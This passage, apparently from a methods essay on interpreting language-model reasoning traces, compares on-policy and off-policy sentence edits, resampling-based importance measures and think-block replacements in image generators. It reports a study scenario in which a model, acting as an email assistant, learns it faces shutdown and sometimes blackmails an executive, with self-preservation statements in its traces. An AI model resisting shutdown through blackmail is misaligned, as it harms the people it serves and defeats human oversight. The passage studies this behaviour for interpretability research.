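These models recovered far more often than Qwen3-14B did from its own bad starts, most likely because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. Testing on such problems shows clearly what an edit does to a working solution, but gives little evidence about problems at the limit of a model's ability.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

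An inserted sentence may have no effect because the model's output doesn't depend on its meaning, or because it fits so badly that the model ignores it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar separates these possibilities by comparing on-policy edits, which use text the model could plausibly have written after the preceding reasoning, with off-policy edits, which use text that is handwritten or comes from another context.

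In the main test, the model is an office email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and in some runs it decides to blackmail him. In a second scenario, the model may decide to report wrongdoing. The experimenters inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or other runs of the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

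All three kinds of off-policy sentence barely changed how often the model went through with the action. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. Testing only handwritten sentences would have suggested that doubts and ethical concerns in the trace hardly influence the decision. Unfamiliar text can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

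The sentences from the same model's other runs show that matching the model's style isn't enough. A sentence also has to fit the reasoning before it, just as a resampled activation has to fit the rest of the run.

In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan shifted just after 62–65% of the inserted off-policy sentences and 67% of the on-policy ones. The gap in final decisions was much larger, which suggests that the model often responded to the off-policy sentences at first but later returned to its original plan.

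However, on-policy sentences, which the model writes itself, may also differ in meaning from handwritten ones. An on-policy doubt can refer to details of the situation, while a handwritten doubt may be more general. Some of the larger effect of on-policy sentences could therefore come from stronger content rather than a better fit with the model's usual output. One could test this by rewriting them in another style while keeping every detail.

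### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

To stop the model from writing a deleted sentence again, the experimenters in *Thought Branches* generate the rest of the trace repeatedly. Whenever a sentence with a similar meaning reappears, they generate a new continuation from that point, until the idea stays away. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance as

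$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent throughout})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

All types of sentence in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important under a simpler measure, which replaced a sentence once and didn't check whether the idea returned. When the experimenters kept the idea out completely, sentences that formed a plan mattered more than the others. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of replacement, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Macar treats this as suggestive evidence about what drives the behaviour, since the method is based only on the text and not on the model's internal computation.

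### What on-policy resampling can't reach

On-policy resampling can only test sentences that the model sometimes writes on its own. It can't show what a model would do with a proof step it is unable to discover, or with a false belief that only an attacker would plant. Rare sentences also take many samples to find. If a suitable one appears once in 10,000 attempts, finding it takes about 10,000 samples on average at each position.

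Removing an idea from a trace has the same limit in reverse. If the idea returns in 97 of 100 continuations, the estimate of its importance rests on the other three, which may be unusual in other ways. For instance, the model might have misread the situation in those runs, which could explain both the missing idea and the different outcome.

Such cases require off-policy text. As in the twin test for latent thoughts, a specific predicted outcome is then stronger evidence than no change. If nothing changes, the model may have rejected the text only because it didn't fit.

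Moving a real trace to a slightly different prompt is a useful compromise. *Thought Branches* also studied questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. The experimenters chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the trace, and had it complete the trace 100 times.

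The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence was responsible, so removing one sentence at a time would probably have missed the effect. The text wasn't strictly on-policy, because the model had written it after seeing a hint, but it was plausible enough to still influence the answer.

### A wider set of replacements

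Some image generators write a short plan, or think block, before they draw, and usually draw better pictures when they do. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) is a good example of how to choose replacements for a think block. The study changed only the plan and kept the generator and its random settings the same. The prompts described an object without naming it, and another model scored each picture from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct object.

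| Text in the think block | Average length (words) | Score | Gain over no plan, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.88 | – |
| General advice about photography | 139 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| One sentence from an unrelated language model | 30 | 1.24 | +0.34 |
| The generator's own reasoning | 131 | 1.27 | +0.40 |
| The benchmark's description of the object | 37 | 1.51 | +0.64 |

The generator mainly needs to be told what to draw. The filler shows that extra words are not the reason for the improvement, and the outside sentence shows that the generator doesn't need its own reasoning. Without these two controls, comparing the first and fourth rows would suggest that the generator benefits from planning. Xu and colleagues found similar results with two other image systems.

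The correct description also showed that the generator could use information it rarely produced, which on-policy resampling could not easily have tested. On the 83 prompts where the generator couldn't name the object when asked, its own reasoning raised the score by only 0.21, while the correct description raised it by 0.56.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the text reached the drawing model. In one of the other systems, that model reads only the first 77 tokens of its input. Cutting the plan at that point left 272 of 286 pictures exactly the same, because the drawing model had never received the rest. Any edit beyond the limit would have had no effect.

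The scores don't transfer to language models, where the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer. Even for images, Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the value of the text once it is written. The generator, or the outside language model, may have needed several steps of reasoning to identify the object.
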